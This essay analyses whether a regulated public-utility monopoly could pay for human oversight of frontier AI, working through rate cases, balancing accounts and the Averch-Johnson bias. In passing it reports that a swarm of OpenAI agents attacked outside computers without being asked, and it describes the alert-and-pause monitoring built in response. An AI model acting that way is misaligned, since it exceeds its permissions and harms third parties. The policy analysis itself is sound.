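# Paying for AI oversight through a regulated monopoly: the public-utility model and its record

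## Why a utility monopoly is considered as a way to pay for AI oversight

A public utility is a company that supplies a service most people cannot do without, such as electricity or water, and is supervised by a public regulator. The law usually keeps rivals out of its territory, and in return the utility must serve everyone there at prices the regulator sets. Because those prices cover the costs the regulator has approved, a utility can pay for things that a company in a competitive market has reason to cut, such as power stations that stand idle most of the year or laboratories whose work brings returns decades later.

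Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, suggested that regulators may need to treat the producers of the most advanced AI models much like public utilities. They were concerned with prices, access and quality as well as safety. A narrower question is whether a utility monopoly could pay for human oversight, meaning people who check, approve, correct or stop what AI systems do, together with the evaluators, auditors and tools they need. This question concerns frontier AI providers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which train and sell access to the most capable general-purpose models.

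### What oversight costs a provider

Part of the cost of oversight is the time people spend reviewing an AI system's output before anyone relies on it. The Decoder reports that Claude models write over 90% of the code at Anthropic, and that human code review has become the new bottleneck there. Suppose a change to a program once took nine hours to write and one hour to review. If AI cuts the writing to a few minutes, review still takes an hour but goes from a tenth of the job to nearly all of it. So the better the models get, the more time a provider could save by reviewing less.

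Evaluators, who may be company employees or outsiders, test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, which he heads, to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own staff. He pointed to a similar practice in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan for these evaluators to come from several organisations, verify safety practices and report incidents. Part of the cost is staff time, because employees have to give the evaluators access to systems and answer their questions.

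Monitoring continues for as long as the systems run. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked outside computers without being asked to. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI has since introduced tools that alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and trigger a pause if staff cannot resolve the alert in that window. Responding to these alerts requires staff on duty at all hours. Anthropic built a similar system and, from April, moved about 150 product engineers to security work.

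Safety work can also delay the release of new models. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

No leading company appears to publish how much money it spends on human oversight. The nearest figure is a share of computing power. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development computing power between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That estimate covers one week at one company and leaves out wages and auditors' fees. The safety work it counts need not involve any person checking what a model does.

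Outsiders want better data from AI companies. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed measures for companies to track, partly to learn whether oversight can keep pace as AI takes over more of the research. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants regular reports on how compute is used, verified by outside auditors. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, include a mock-up of such a report that gives hypothetical figures of 4% of compute for safeguard classifiers, the programs that screen for misuse, and 64% for capabilities research.

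If each of Anthropic's 150 reassigned engineers cost $1 million a year, a deliberately high guess, the group would cost $150 million a year, or $37.5 million a quarter. That is about 0.2% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz (2026) puts at $16.8 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on its prospectus for selling shares to the public. Delay could cost far more. Revenue had grown by 45% in three months, or about 13% a month. If holding back new models for a month set revenue growth back by a month, Anthropic would lose nearly $2 billion of a quarter's revenue, about as much as its entire adjusted operating profit. The true loss would probably be smaller, because not all growth comes from new models, but it would still look large next to the cost of the engineers.

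### Whether a company that pays for oversight loses to one that does not

The case for a protected monopoly starts from the worry that competition discourages oversight. Suppose two providers each spend $10 to serve a customer, and one spends another $1 on oversight. If customers cannot see the difference, or do not care because an accident would mostly hurt other people, the provider without that expense can charge $10.50 and take the business. Oversight can also put a provider behind in development, because waiting for evaluators or giving them processors leaves less time and compute for building the next model.

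Vipra and Korinek thought that competitive pressure might lead producers to release products faster and invest less in safety research, and that producers in a concentrated market might take more account of the risks. Anthropic warned in its safety policy, in a passage quoted by PC Gamer, that if one developer paused and others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its own research. Anthropic also expects that its published measurements would shift if companies coordinated on a slower pace, which suggests that rivalry now affects them.

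Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom but describes a "Race to the Top" that works against it. In his account, job candidates choose the company with the better safety practice and tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then take an interest in the practice. This is a chief executive's testimony about his own firm. The November pause is stronger evidence, because Anthropic took a step that may cost it sales while its rivals remained free to release. But the pause is only days old, so it is too early to tell whether customers will leave.

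Anthropic can also afford reviewers. By Mowshowitz's count, it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand. It fears losing its place in the AI race, and higher prices would not restore that place if competitors kept advancing. For a provider this rich, the utility model's exclusion of rivals may matter more than its guarantee that customers will cover costs.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, examined a neighbouring part of the market with a mathematical model, and competition comes out of it rather better than the worry implies. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. They might be travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The firms bear the cost when the chatbot gives bad legal advice; the provider is not liable. First the provider decides how much to invest in safety. Each firm then bargains with it over an access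 fee, and decides how much safety training to add with its own data. Finally the firms choose how much to sell. A firm's cost per unit is

c = a + b / N^β

Here, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b measures how expensive accidents are. N is the safety investment in the firm's version of the model, including the firm's own investment and whatever carries over from the provider's. β determines how quickly accidents fall as N grows.

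Competition leads firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the profit of the whole industry. A firm with a safer chatbot has lower costs and so takes sales from the others, which raises its own profit but gains the industry as a whole nothing. In Tsoy's formulas, with five firms, products that are moderately good substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and β = 1, each firm's investment target is about 50% above the industry optimum. But each firm also sells less when it has more competitors, so it has less reason to invest. With the same substitutability and β, going from two firms to five lowers each firm's target by about 17%.

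The provider may invest too little because its safety work helps every firm, but it collects only what it can win in bargaining over fees. Suppose it charges flat subscriptions and wins half of the surplus, its safety data transfer only partly to the firms' tasks (ρ = 0.5), and the firms add their own training. Under Tsoy's formulas, the provider then invests about a quarter of the industry optimum.

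Tsoy's model covers lower-impact errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, but not catastrophic risks. This omission matters because the firms in the model invest in safety only to avoid costs that fall on them, and the costs of a catastrophe would fall mostly on other people. The model also treats safety investment as spending on training data, whereas human oversight requires people's labor. Because it has only one provider, the model cannot be used to test the worry about rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI.

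In Tsoy's model, the provider has no rivals but may still underinvest in safety, because others receive much of the benefit. Protecting a provider from competition would therefore not be enough. The provider would also need a way to charge for the safety it supplies, or a requirement to supply it. Tsoy finds that a minimum standard for the provider never lowers total investment in safety, though a very strict one can drive the provider out of the market.

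### Natural monopoly and the regulatory bargain

Utilities combine shelter with orders of this kind, and the traditional reason for sheltering them is cost. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more firms could. Write C(Q) for the cost of producing a quantity Q. For two firms the condition is

C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

however they divide the output between them. Take a water company that must spend $100 on pipes before it delivers anything, and then $1 for each unit of water. One company delivering 100 units spends $200, or $2 a unit. Two companies delivering 50 units each lay two sets of pipes and spend $150 apiece. That makes $300 in all, or $3 a unit.

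Competition works badly in such a market. If the two companies try to win each other's customers, each has reason to cut its price towards $1, the cost of supplying one more unit. At that price, neither recovers what it spent on its pipes. If one of them fails, the survivor can charge as much as customers will pay.

Some oversight costs are largely fixed, like the cost of the pipes. Testing a model before release costs about as much for a thousand users as for a hundred million. If testing adds $20 to each company's fixed cost in the example, the cost per unit rises to $2.20 with one company and $3.40 with two. The costs of monitoring and review grow with use, so a monopoly saves less on them. Vipra and Korinek saw a strong tendency towards natural monopoly in frontier AI because training a model costs a great deal and each further use costs very little. However, several providers still compete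 in frontier AI at the end of 2026.

The law usually deals with a natural monopoly through the regulatory bargain. The state gives one company an exclusive franchise, the right to be the only supplier in a territory. In return, the company accepts a duty to serve anyone there who will pay the regulated price, including customers who are expensive to reach. A commission sets the company's prices to cover its approved costs plus a fair return, which is enough profit for investors to keep supplying capital. The commission also inspects the accounts and can stop the company from charging customers for wasteful spending.

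These terms depend on one another. Without the franchise, a newcomer could take the customers who are cheapest to serve and leave the utility with the rest. A utility with a franchise but no price control could overcharge. And if the commission held prices so low that investors earned nothing, nobody would pay for new pipes.

If the bargain were applied to AI, a commission could approve a budget for reviewers, evaluators and monitoring. The provider would add the cost to its prices, and customers could not avoid it by switching to a provider that skipped this oversight.

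Customers would therefore pay, though they are not the only possible source of funding. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking extra compute for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. Taking it from capability research delays them, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but makes customers wait for better services. In Gan's baseline, customer-funded safety work that uses most of its compute early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also slows capability research. The starting probabilities are assumptions, and compute for research is not the same as people checking models.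 Still, the result gives some support to the idea that charging customers could make AI a good deal safer without delaying new capabilities.

### Five conditions

Whether a utility monopoly would in fact pay for human oversight depends on five conditions.

1. **The provider can recover the costs in its prices.** Wages and auditors' fees leave invoices that a commission can approve. Delay leaves none, and it may be the largest cost.
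2. **The provider gains by spending on oversight rather than on something else.** Recovering a cost only leaves the company no worse off. If it earns more from another kind of approved spending, its managers will propose that instead.
3. **Rivals without oversight stay out.** For AI these include foreign developers and anyone who runs a model with freely downloadable weights, as well as other domestic companies.
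4. **The money reaches its purpose.** A company can collect money for oversight and spend it on other things, or hire reviewers who approve whatever they see. The commission has to notice and object, which is harder if it has come to serve the company it regulates.
5. **The loss in price and innovation is worth bearing.** Customers of a monopoly cannot leave when it charges too much or improves too slowly. The oversight has to prevent enough harm to justify what they give up.

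## How a regulator turns costs into prices

A utility recovers its costs through a rate case, a public proceeding in which a commission decides how much the company may collect and what it may charge. Netz (1998), in a survey of price regulation, likens the procedure to a court hearing. An American state commission has a professional staff and one to seven members, usually appointed by the governor. The utility files written testimony supporting the prices it wants, and consumer groups, rivals and others typically reply 30 to 90 days later. In California, the parties can also cross-examine witnesses (California Public Utilities Commission, 2025).

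The first task is to work out the revenue requirement, the total that the company may collect from its customers in a year:

revenue requirement = operating expenses + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × rate base)

Operating expenses are yearly costs such as wages. The rate base is the money invested in lasting assets, less the part customers have already paid back through depreciation. The allowed return is the percentage the company may earn on the rate base, and it has to cover interest on debt as well as profit for shareholders.

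### Expenses and the rate base

The commission first chooses a test year, a twelve-month period whose costs and sales it uses to set the new prices. According to Netz, this is usually the latest year with complete data. The CPUC uses a future year for water companies, so the figures are estimates. A past year gives auditors real invoices to check, but it works better for a business that changes slowly. If an AI provider grew as fast as Anthropic did in 2026, its test-year figures could be out of date before the hearings ended.

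The staff then examine the operating expenses. They compare wages and fuel costs with those of similar companies, hire outside experts, and search the accounts for items such as baseball tickets for the chief executive's family (Joskow 2007, *Regulation of Natural Monopoly*). The commission can disallow a cost it finds unreasonable, which leaves shareholders to pay it.

A commission would probably let an AI provider include reviewers' wages in its prices. Netz calls operating expenses typically uncontroversial, and the U.S. Supreme Court held in a 1923 Missouri telephone case that a commission may not overrule directors who honestly judge an expense to be necessary. Judging how many reviewers are enough would be harder. A commission can compare electricity companies because many of them do the same job in different territories, but if one AI provider served the whole country, its commission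 would have no second company to compare it with.

For decades, courts heard disputes over how to value the rate base. In 1920 the West Virginia commission set prices for the company that supplied water to Bluefield. Estimates of the value of the company's property ran from $365,445, its original cost less depreciation, to $1,194,663, the cost of rebuilding it at 1920 prices, less depreciation. The commission chose $460,000. In *Bluefield Water Works & Improvement Company v. Public Service Commission* (1923), the Supreme Court faulted the commission for giving too little weight to the higher prices of the time.

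In the Missouri telephone case, *State ex rel. Southwestern Bell Telephone Co. v. Public Service Commission* (1923), Justice Brandeis proposed the simpler rule that investors should earn a fair return on the amount they had prudently invested. Joskow writes that this had become the main method by the end of the Second World War. Suppose a company builds a data centre for $10 billion and writes it off over ten years. Customers pay $1 billion of depreciation each year. After four years, $6 billion remains in the rate base, so at a 10% return customers pay another $600 million in the fifth year. If the allowed return equals the cost of capital, which is the return investors require, Joskow notes that the present value of all these payments equals the original cost.

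The rule can go wrong when technology changes quickly. According to Joskow, telephone companies wrote off their mechanical switches too slowly and still had them on the books at more than their market value when competition arrived. AI processors could present the same problem.

### The allowed return and its legal floor

A company raises money from several sources, so its allowed return is a weighted average. In Joskow's example, half of the capital is debt at 8%, a tenth is preferred stock (shares with a fixed dividend) at 6%, and the remaining 40% comes from ordinary shareholders. If those shareholders require 13.5%, the average is

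(0.5 × 8%) + (0.1 × 6%) + (0.4 × 13.5%) = 10%

A commission can read interest rates from the loan contracts, but it has to estimate the return shareholders require. The most common method divides the dividend by the share price and adds the expected growth rate. For a $100 share with a $5 dividend and expected growth of 8.5%, the required return is 13.5%. Whittaker (1991), in *The Discounted Cash Flow Methodology*, objects that this method assumes investors price shares rationally. The method would also give a commission little help with an AI company that paid no dividend and whose growth nobody could predict.

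The Constitution limits how low a regulator can set prices, because a price that denies investors a fair return takes their property without compensation. In Bluefield, the commission had allowed a return of 6% on $460,000, or $27,600 a year, and the U.S. Supreme Court found this too low. The Court said a utility may earn what businesses of similar risk earn in the same region at the same time, but has no right to the profits of "highly profitable enterprises or speculative ventures".

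The Court restated the standard in *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas Co.* (1944). Hope sold West Virginia gas to distributors in Ohio and Pennsylvania. Using 1940 as the test year, the federal commission started from an original cost of $51,957,416, subtracted $22,328,016 for depreciation and used-up gas, and added about $4.1 million for working capital and other items. This gave a rate base of $33,712,526. A 6.5% return on that base came to $2,191,314 a year, but Hope had been earning at least $5,801,171. The commission ordered Hope to cut its yearly revenue by the difference. Hope's largest customer had been paying 36.5 cents per thousand cubic feet, which had to fall by at least 7 cents.

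Hope had asked for 8% on a rate base of $66 million. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the commission and held that a rate order should be judged by its result, whatever method the commission used. The return should match that of businesses with similar risks, preserve the company's credit and let it attract capital. Commissions no longer had to consider the cost of rebuilding a utility's property at current prices. The Court also repeated an earlier warning that regulation does not guarantee a profit.

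A commission for AI would have to decide whether to treat the cost of training a model or building a monitoring tool as an expense or as capital. A similar dispute arose in the Hope case, when the company wanted to add about $17 million to its rate base, mostly well-drilling and other costs that it had previously booked as operating expenses. The commission refused because customers would have paid twice. Customers would pay for an expense within the year, and the company would earn nothing on it. They would pay for capital over several years, plus a return, which gives managers a reason to prefer capital.

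### An invented AI provider

Take an AI provider with operating expenses of $20 billion, depreciation of $8 billion, taxes of $2 billion, a rate base of $40 billion and an allowed return of 10%. Its revenue requirement is

$20bn + $8bn + $2bn + (10% × $40bn) = $34bn

Now the provider hires 8,500 people at $200,000 each, a total of $1.7 billion, to review what its AI systems do. If the commission approves the expense, the revenue requirement rises by 5%, to $35.7 billion. The return stays at $4 billion because wages add nothing to the rate base, so customers pay for the reviewers and shareholders neither gain nor lose.

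To set prices, the commission divides the total by the number of units it expects the company to sell. If it expects 34 billion, the price per unit rises from $1.00 to $1.05. Shareholders still carry some risk. If sales come in 2% below the forecast, revenue falls about $0.7 billion short, and the company loses that amount minus what it saves by serving fewer customers.

The commission also decides how to divide the cost among customers. Joskow notes that regulators have a good deal of freedom in allocating costs shared among several services. A commission could spread the $1.7 billion evenly, or charge all of it to businesses that run AI agents, whose work may need the most checking. If those businesses supplied half of the revenue, the prices they pay would rise by 10% and other customers' prices would stay the same.

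The allowed return could add more to customers' bills than the reviewers do. People who invest in AI companies for rapid growth may want far more than 10%. At 20%, the return in the example would double to $8 billion, and the extra $4 billion would cost customers more than twice as much as the review. An exclusive franchise should lower the return investors require, because it removes the risk of losing to a rival. Somers (1967), in *The "End Result" Approach to Public Utility Regulation*, describes regulation as limiting both investors' large gains and some of their losses. Investors who bought shares for the large gains would probably resist giving them up for that protection.

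### Prudence review and the "used and useful" test

A commission can refuse to add some of what a utility builds to the rate base. In a prudence review, usually held after the money is spent, it decides whether the spending was reasonable. For a new plant, Netz explains, it asks whether customers needed the plant and whether something cheaper would have done. The best-known disallowances concerned nuclear power stations, and some of the utilities that built them went bankrupt as a result.

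Some states also require an asset to be "used and useful", meaning that it serves customers. A plant can pass the prudence review and fail this test if building it was sensible but demand never appeared. In *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989), the Supreme Court let Pennsylvania keep the cost of cancelled nuclear plants out of prices even though the utilities had spent the money prudently.

The test would work against oversight if a commission applied it strictly to AI. Suppose a provider spends $5 billion training a model, books the cost as capital, and then learns from its evaluators that the model is too dangerous to release. An unreleased model serves nobody, so the provider would lose the $5 billion. If it released the model anyway, it could recover the full amount and earn a return. To avoid rewarding release, the commission would have to promise recovery for models that a provider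 trained prudently and then withheld on safety grounds, and customers would then pay for models they could never use.

If a $5 billion model waits three months for evaluation and the commission adds it to the rate base only on release, the company loses $125 million at an allowed return of 10% a year. The commission can make up for this by adding the cost of financing the wait to the model's value in the rate base. But the formula doesn't account for sales lost during the wait. A protected monopoly would mind those lost sales less than Anthropic or OpenAI would today, because its allowed profit depends on its rate base and no rival could take its customers while it waited.

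### What happens between rate cases

Once the commission sets prices, they generally stay in force until the next rate case, which may be years away. The delay between a change in the company's costs and the matching change in its prices is called regulatory lag. If the company cuts its costs, it keeps the savings during this delay.

Suppose the invented provider wins approval for $1.7 billion of human review and then spends only $1.2 billion. It still collects $35.7 billion, so the $0.5 billion it cut from review becomes profit. Leaving tax aside, its return rises from $4 billion to $4.5 billion, or from 10% to 11.25% of the rate base. At the next rate case, the commission may take the $1.2 billion actually spent as the proper amount for review. If it does, customers will pay $0.5 billion a year less, but the company will keep what it has already gained, because commissions generally cannot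 reopen past prices. In the Hope case, the federal commission found that Hope had overcharged its largest customer by $3,219,551 in 1940 alone, but it had no power to order repayment.

Lag also reduces a company's return when it adds reviewers. If the provider responds to an accident by spending another $0.3 billion on reviewers before the next rate case, its return drops to $3.7 billion.

Many economists value regulatory lag because it rewards efficiency. Dismukes (2015), in *Incentives, Risk and the Changing Nature of Utility Regulation*, calls it the primary incentive mechanism in traditional regulation and compares it to the pressure of a competitive market. *Regulatory lag fallacy*, an article in Public Utilities Fortnightly, disputes this, arguing that inflation may raise costs by far more than any efficiency could save, in which case the company loses money however well it is run.

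Regulatory lag may work well for ordinary costs, but it suits oversight badly. Customers still get their bills when an electricity company finds a cheaper way to send them, but if an AI provider dismisses a thousand reviewers, its customers may notice nothing until something goes wrong. The commission cannot easily tell whether the provider has become more efficient or merely careless.

The commission can at least find out that the money went unspent. California's *Public Utilities Code section 740.23* requires electricity and gas companies to report what the commission authorised and what they spent for each category of work over the past ten years, with labour separated from other costs. Such a report would show the unspent $0.5 billion but would not by itself return it to customers.

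### Trackers and balancing accounts

A cost tracker, one of two devices that take away the profit from underspending, lets a utility recover a particular cost outside the general rate case. The energy research group RMI explains in *Careful Management Of Cost Trackers* (2025) that trackers are meant for costs that are volatile, beyond the company's control and large enough to threaten its finances. Fuel is the standard example. Utilities in over twenty states automatically pass all fuel and purchased-power costs on to customers, according to the Regulatory Assistance Project, which advises regulators.

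A balancing account records what the company collects for a purpose and what it spends on it, and the commission adjusts later prices to make up the difference. The *Practical Ratemaking Guide* (2025) from NASUCA, the association of state consumer advocates, describes such accounts as a way to avoid retroactive ratemaking, or changing past prices. The commission announces in advance that it will make the adjustment, so it does not have to reopen an old decision.

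With a balancing account for the $1.7 billion, if the provider spends only $1.2 billion, it gives back $0.5 billion to its customers through lower prices the next year, and its return stays at $4 billion. If it spends $2 billion, customers pay the extra $0.3 billion. A commission could instead choose a one-way account, which gives unspent money back to customers but makes shareholders pay for overspending. This gives the company some reason to control costs, but it would also make the company slower to hire after an accident.

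The same protection gives the company less reason to spend carefully. Costello (2009), in *How Should Regulators View Cost Trackers?*, argued that state commissions had neglected this drawback. Regulatory lag and after-the-fact reviews both deter waste, but trackers reduce their effect, and commissions may look less closely at whether tracked spending was prudent. If pay for the 8,500 reviewers rose from $200,000 to $250,000 each, a tracker would pass the additional $425 million on to customers. Daniel (2026), in slides for RMI, adds the risk of double recovery, in which a company collects the same cost through both the tracker and its ordinary prices. For example, a company could easily recover the same pay twice for a security engineer who spends half the week on oversight.

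Commissions can respond by examining tracked costs more thoroughly. Daniel describes reviews ranging from a quick check that an expense fits the tracker's purpose to a full prudence review like that of a rate case. Several states make utilities bear part of any change in fuel costs. Cost-sharing would be awkward for AI oversight because it would reward the provider for doing less of it. If shareholders bore 10% of extra spending and kept 10% of savings, the provider would gain $50 million by cutting $500 million of review.

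The usual grounds for a tracker don't apply to human review, because the provider decides how many people to hire. The better argument for one is that wasting some of this budget may do less harm than neglecting review. If a tenth of the $1.7 billion were wasted, customers would lose $170 million, or about half a percent of their bills. That may be worth paying to stop the company from profiting when it dismisses reviewers. But a balancing account only makes the company indifferent between spending the money and returning it, so managers who find that review slows their work would still have a reason to spend less.

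### Taxation by regulation

The extra 5% on customers' bills looks much like a tax. Posner (1971), in *Taxation by Regulation*, made that comparison for regulated industries in general. He argued that regulators use prices as a branch of public finance. In Chakravorti and Spiegel's summary, the regulator sets prices artificially high in one part of the market and uses the profits to keep them artificially low in another. The motive may be fairness, universal service or the wish to please a politically useful group. Posner's argument would explain why so many regulated companies provided some services at a loss, sometimes indefinitely, and covered the loss with profits from others. Economists of the time usually assumed that regulation either imitated competition or protected companies from it, and neither view explained this practice.

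How well the comparison fits human oversight depends on who benefits. A reviewer who catches faulty code before it reaches the customer is part of the service. If the reviewer stops an AI agent from attacking somebody else's computers, the benefit goes to people who may never have bought the service. Customers are then paying for a public good, although their own use of AI creates the danger.

Many economists would rather pay for public goods from general taxation. Brooks, Galle and Maher (2018) give the standard reasons in *Cross-Subsidies*: a charge on one product distorts what people buy, and a wider tax base allows a lower rate. The $1.7 billion adds 5% to AI customers' bills, but under general taxation it would cost about $5 per US resident. The distortion argument is weaker where the product causes harm, because a higher price then discourages some harmful use as well as harmless use.

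The political objection is that no legislature votes on the charge. A government that wants to spend $1.7 billion normally has to budget for it and answer for the taxes that fund it. A commission can add the same sum to customers' bills by a majority vote of its few members. The preface to Zeckhauser's *Using the Wrong Tool* (1981), which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published, warned that regulation could serve nearly every purpose for which governments tax and spend. A limit on taxes might therefore only move the spending to where it is less visible.

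Brooks and colleagues doubt that budgets restrain governments as much as this objection assumes, and they see advantages in keeping some spending outside them. Programmes that need new money from Congress every year are more likely to lose it than programmes with automatic funding, and legislators take money from large budget items to pay for other plans. Oversight paid for through prices would not depend on Congress's yearly decisions, though a commission could still cut it at the next rate case. The same protection also makes a badly designed programme harder to end.

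The Hope case suggests that a legislature would have to act at least once. West Virginia, where the gas came from, argued that the federal commission should consider how lower prices would affect the state's tax revenue, its other industries and the conservation of its gas. The U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the history of the Natural Gas Act and concluded that Congress had not entrusted those matters to the commission. By the same reasoning, a commission that charged AI customers for the protection of outsiders would be more likely to survive a court challenge if a statute named that purpose. Legislators would then vote on the principle, and the commission would still set the amount.

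## Why regulated firms favour capital over staff

A commission can make sure that a company loses nothing by hiring reviewers, but the company may do better by buying equipment, because only capital earns a return. If the allowed return is higher than the cost of capital, every extra dollar of plant adds to shareholders' profit. Averch and Johnson (1962) found that a profit-seeking monopoly under this kind of regulation would not produce at the lowest cost. Economists now call its tendency to use more capital, relative to labour, than the cheapest method needs the Averch-Johnson effect.

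### How the bias arises

Suppose a company uses K dollars of capital and L workers. Its revenue, R, depends on both, because they determine how much it can produce and so the price at which it can sell. A worker costs w a year, and r is the cost of capital. The company chooses K and L to make its profit as large as possible:

profit = R − wL − rK

The commission limits what the company earns on its capital. Revenue minus wages, divided by capital, may not exceed the allowed return, s:

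(R − wL) / K ≤ s

Assume that s is higher than r but lower than the return an unregulated monopoly would earn, so the limit makes a difference. Multiplying both sides by K and subtracting rK gives

profit ≤ (s − r) × K

The ceiling on profit therefore rises with capital. If the firm's cost of capital (r) is 8% and its allowed return (s) is 10%, another dollar of capital raises the ceiling by two cents a year, but another worker does not raise it.

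To find what the company will choose, economists put a price, λ, on the ceiling. It measures how much profit would rise if the commission let the company earn one more dollar than the limit allows. λ is above 0 because the ceiling holds profit down. It is below 1 because a company with a looser ceiling would hold less capital, and would lose the margin of s − r that it had been earning on the difference. The company then maximises

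R − wL − rK − λ(R − wL − sK)

At the best choice, a small change in either input leaves this expression unchanged. Let R_L be the revenue that one more worker brings in, and R_K the revenue from one more dollar of capital. For labour, the condition is

(1 − λ)(R_L − w) = 0, so R_L = w

The company hires until the last worker brings in just enough to cover the wage, as an unregulated company would. For capital, the condition is

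(1 − λ)R_K = r − λs, so R_K = r − λ(s − r)/(1 − λ)

The amount subtracted from r is positive, so the company acts as if capital were cheaper than it is. If r is 8%, s is 10% and λ is 0.7, capital appears to cost 8% − (0.7 × 2%)/0.3, or about 3.3%. The company keeps adding plant until the last dollar invested brings in 3.3 cents a year, although investors require 8 cents.

To produce at the lowest cost, a company must choose its inputs so that the ratio of capital's marginal revenue to labour's (R_K/R_L) equals the ratio of the cost of capital to the wage (r/w). In a regulated company, R_K/R_L is smaller than r/w, so the company uses capital for some work that people would do more cheaply.

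The size of the distortion depends on how easily capital can replace labour and how customers respond to prices. For example, suppose output is the square root of K × L, revenue rises with the square root of output, and r is 8%. An unregulated monopoly would then earn 24% on its capital. The table shows what happens as the commission lowers the limit on that return.

| Allowed return | Apparent cost of capital | Capital per worker, compared with the cheapest mix | Extra cost of producing the same output |
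|---|---|---|---|
| 24% (no effect) | 8.0% | 1.0 times | 0% |
| 16% | 5.3% | 1.5 times | 2% |
| 12% | 4.0% | 2.0 times | 6% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 2.4 times | 10% |
| 9% | 3.0% | 2.7 times | 12% |

Customers can gain from regulation despite this waste. With an allowed return of 10%, the company in the example spends 10% more than it needs to, but its price is about 35% lower than the unregulated monopoly's.

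### What the model does not predict

The Averch-Johnson model compares a regulated company only with the cheapest way of making the same output. It does not imply that the company must use more capital per worker than an unregulated monopoly. *The Averch-Johnson Effect*, a set of lecture notes, lists this among several false conclusions that people draw from the model. The two companies usually produce different amounts, and the best mix of capital and labour may change with the amount.

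In the model, the bias grows as the allowed return, s, falls towards the cost of capital, r, as the table shows. A company under a tight profit ceiling could not keep most of what it saved by producing cheaply, so it loses little by being inefficient, while more capital still raises the ceiling. If s equals r, the company earns the same whatever it does, so it has no reason to prefer capital or to control its costs.

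*Disallowances and overcapitalization in the U.S. electric utility industry* offers theoretical evidence that disallowing capital spending, or refusing to let a company recover it from customers, strengthens the Averch-Johnson effect in some cases. This may be because a company that expects to lose part of its investment expects a lower return on the whole, which in the model is equivalent to a tighter ceiling on its rate of return.

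The effect also differs from "gold plating", which means buying equipment that does nothing useful. Czamanski, Henderson and colleagues (1980), in *Regulation as a System of Incentives*, explain that a profit-maximising company has no reason to gold-plate as long as more capital would produce more output, because useful plant raises the ceiling by just as much and also brings in revenue. In the example with λ at 0.7, a dollar of useless plant would cost the company 8 cents a year, and the higher ceiling would be worth only 7. The lecture notes include an exception for cases where extra output would push prices down so far that revenue fell, since idle plant would then raise the ceiling without adding to output.

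The Averch-Johnson effect is harder for a commission to catch than an empty building, because it typically produces a working machine that does its job at too high a price. Such a machine would pass the "used and useful" test.

Czamanski and colleagues also describe a rival model, by Crew and Kleindorfer, in which managers care about the size of their staff as well as profit. The company in this model still uses too much capital, but it also employs more people than it needs, and the surplus staff grows as the allowed return falls towards the cost of capital. Extra staff could help with human oversight, but managers would presumably enlarge the departments they like, which may not include the people with the power to stop a product.

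### Reviewers or equipment

Suppose an AI provider has two ways to check what its systems do. It can employ reviewers for $100 million a year, or it can spend $500 million on plant for automated monitoring and write that sum off over five years. Assume that both methods catch the same problems, and leave out taxes and the cost of running the plant.

The reviewers add $100 million a year to customers' bills and nothing to profit. The automated system adds $150 million to bills in its first year, made up of $100 million of depreciation and a $50 million return to investors at the allowed rate of 10%. If the cost of capital is 8%, investors require only $40 million, so shareholders receive a surplus of $10 million. The surplus falls as the rate base shrinks, to $8 million in the second year and $2 million in the fifth. Discounted at 8%, the five surpluses are worth about $25 million at the time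 of the investment.

On the same basis, customers pay about $525 million for the system and $399 million for five years of reviewers. If the system cost customers less than $399 million, automation would be the cheaper choice. But shareholders gain from the $500 million system, and they would gain more if it cost $600 million.

A commission could refuse the more expensive option if it knew that reviewers would do the work equally well. The provider knows much more than the commission about how well they would do it, and has $25 million at stake. The provider may also prefer automation because human review slows its work. A balancing account would stop it from profiting when it dismisses reviewers, but would not remove the profit on the equipment.

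The allowed return is the same for oversight equipment as for any other kind. A $500 million data centre would earn the same surplus as $500 million of monitoring equipment, and could also help the provider serve more customers or train its next model. Managers guided by profit would choose monitoring equipment over reviewers, but they would also weigh it against everything else the company might build.

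More automated monitoring could still make AI safer, since software can read far more than people can. Problems would arise where software and staff have to work together, as with OpenAI's alert tools, which need staff on duty to respond. A provider that earns a return on the tools but not on the staff may spend too much on the tools and too little on the staff.

A commission could remove the bias by letting the provider earn a return on staff costs. In the example, a margin of about 6.3% on reviewers' wages would be worth as much to shareholders as the automated system, and customers would pay $106.3 million a year. The commission could instead treat wages as capital and let the provider recover each year's pay over the following five years, but that would cost customers more. After five years, the provider would have $300 million of unrecovered wages in its rate base, and customers would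 pay $130 million a year for reviewers who cost $100 million. Most of the extra $30 million would go to investors for financing wages that customers could have paid immediately.

The margin would remove the bias against staff, but because it grows with the payroll, a provider could raise its profit by paying reviewers more than it needed to or by hiring people who found nothing.

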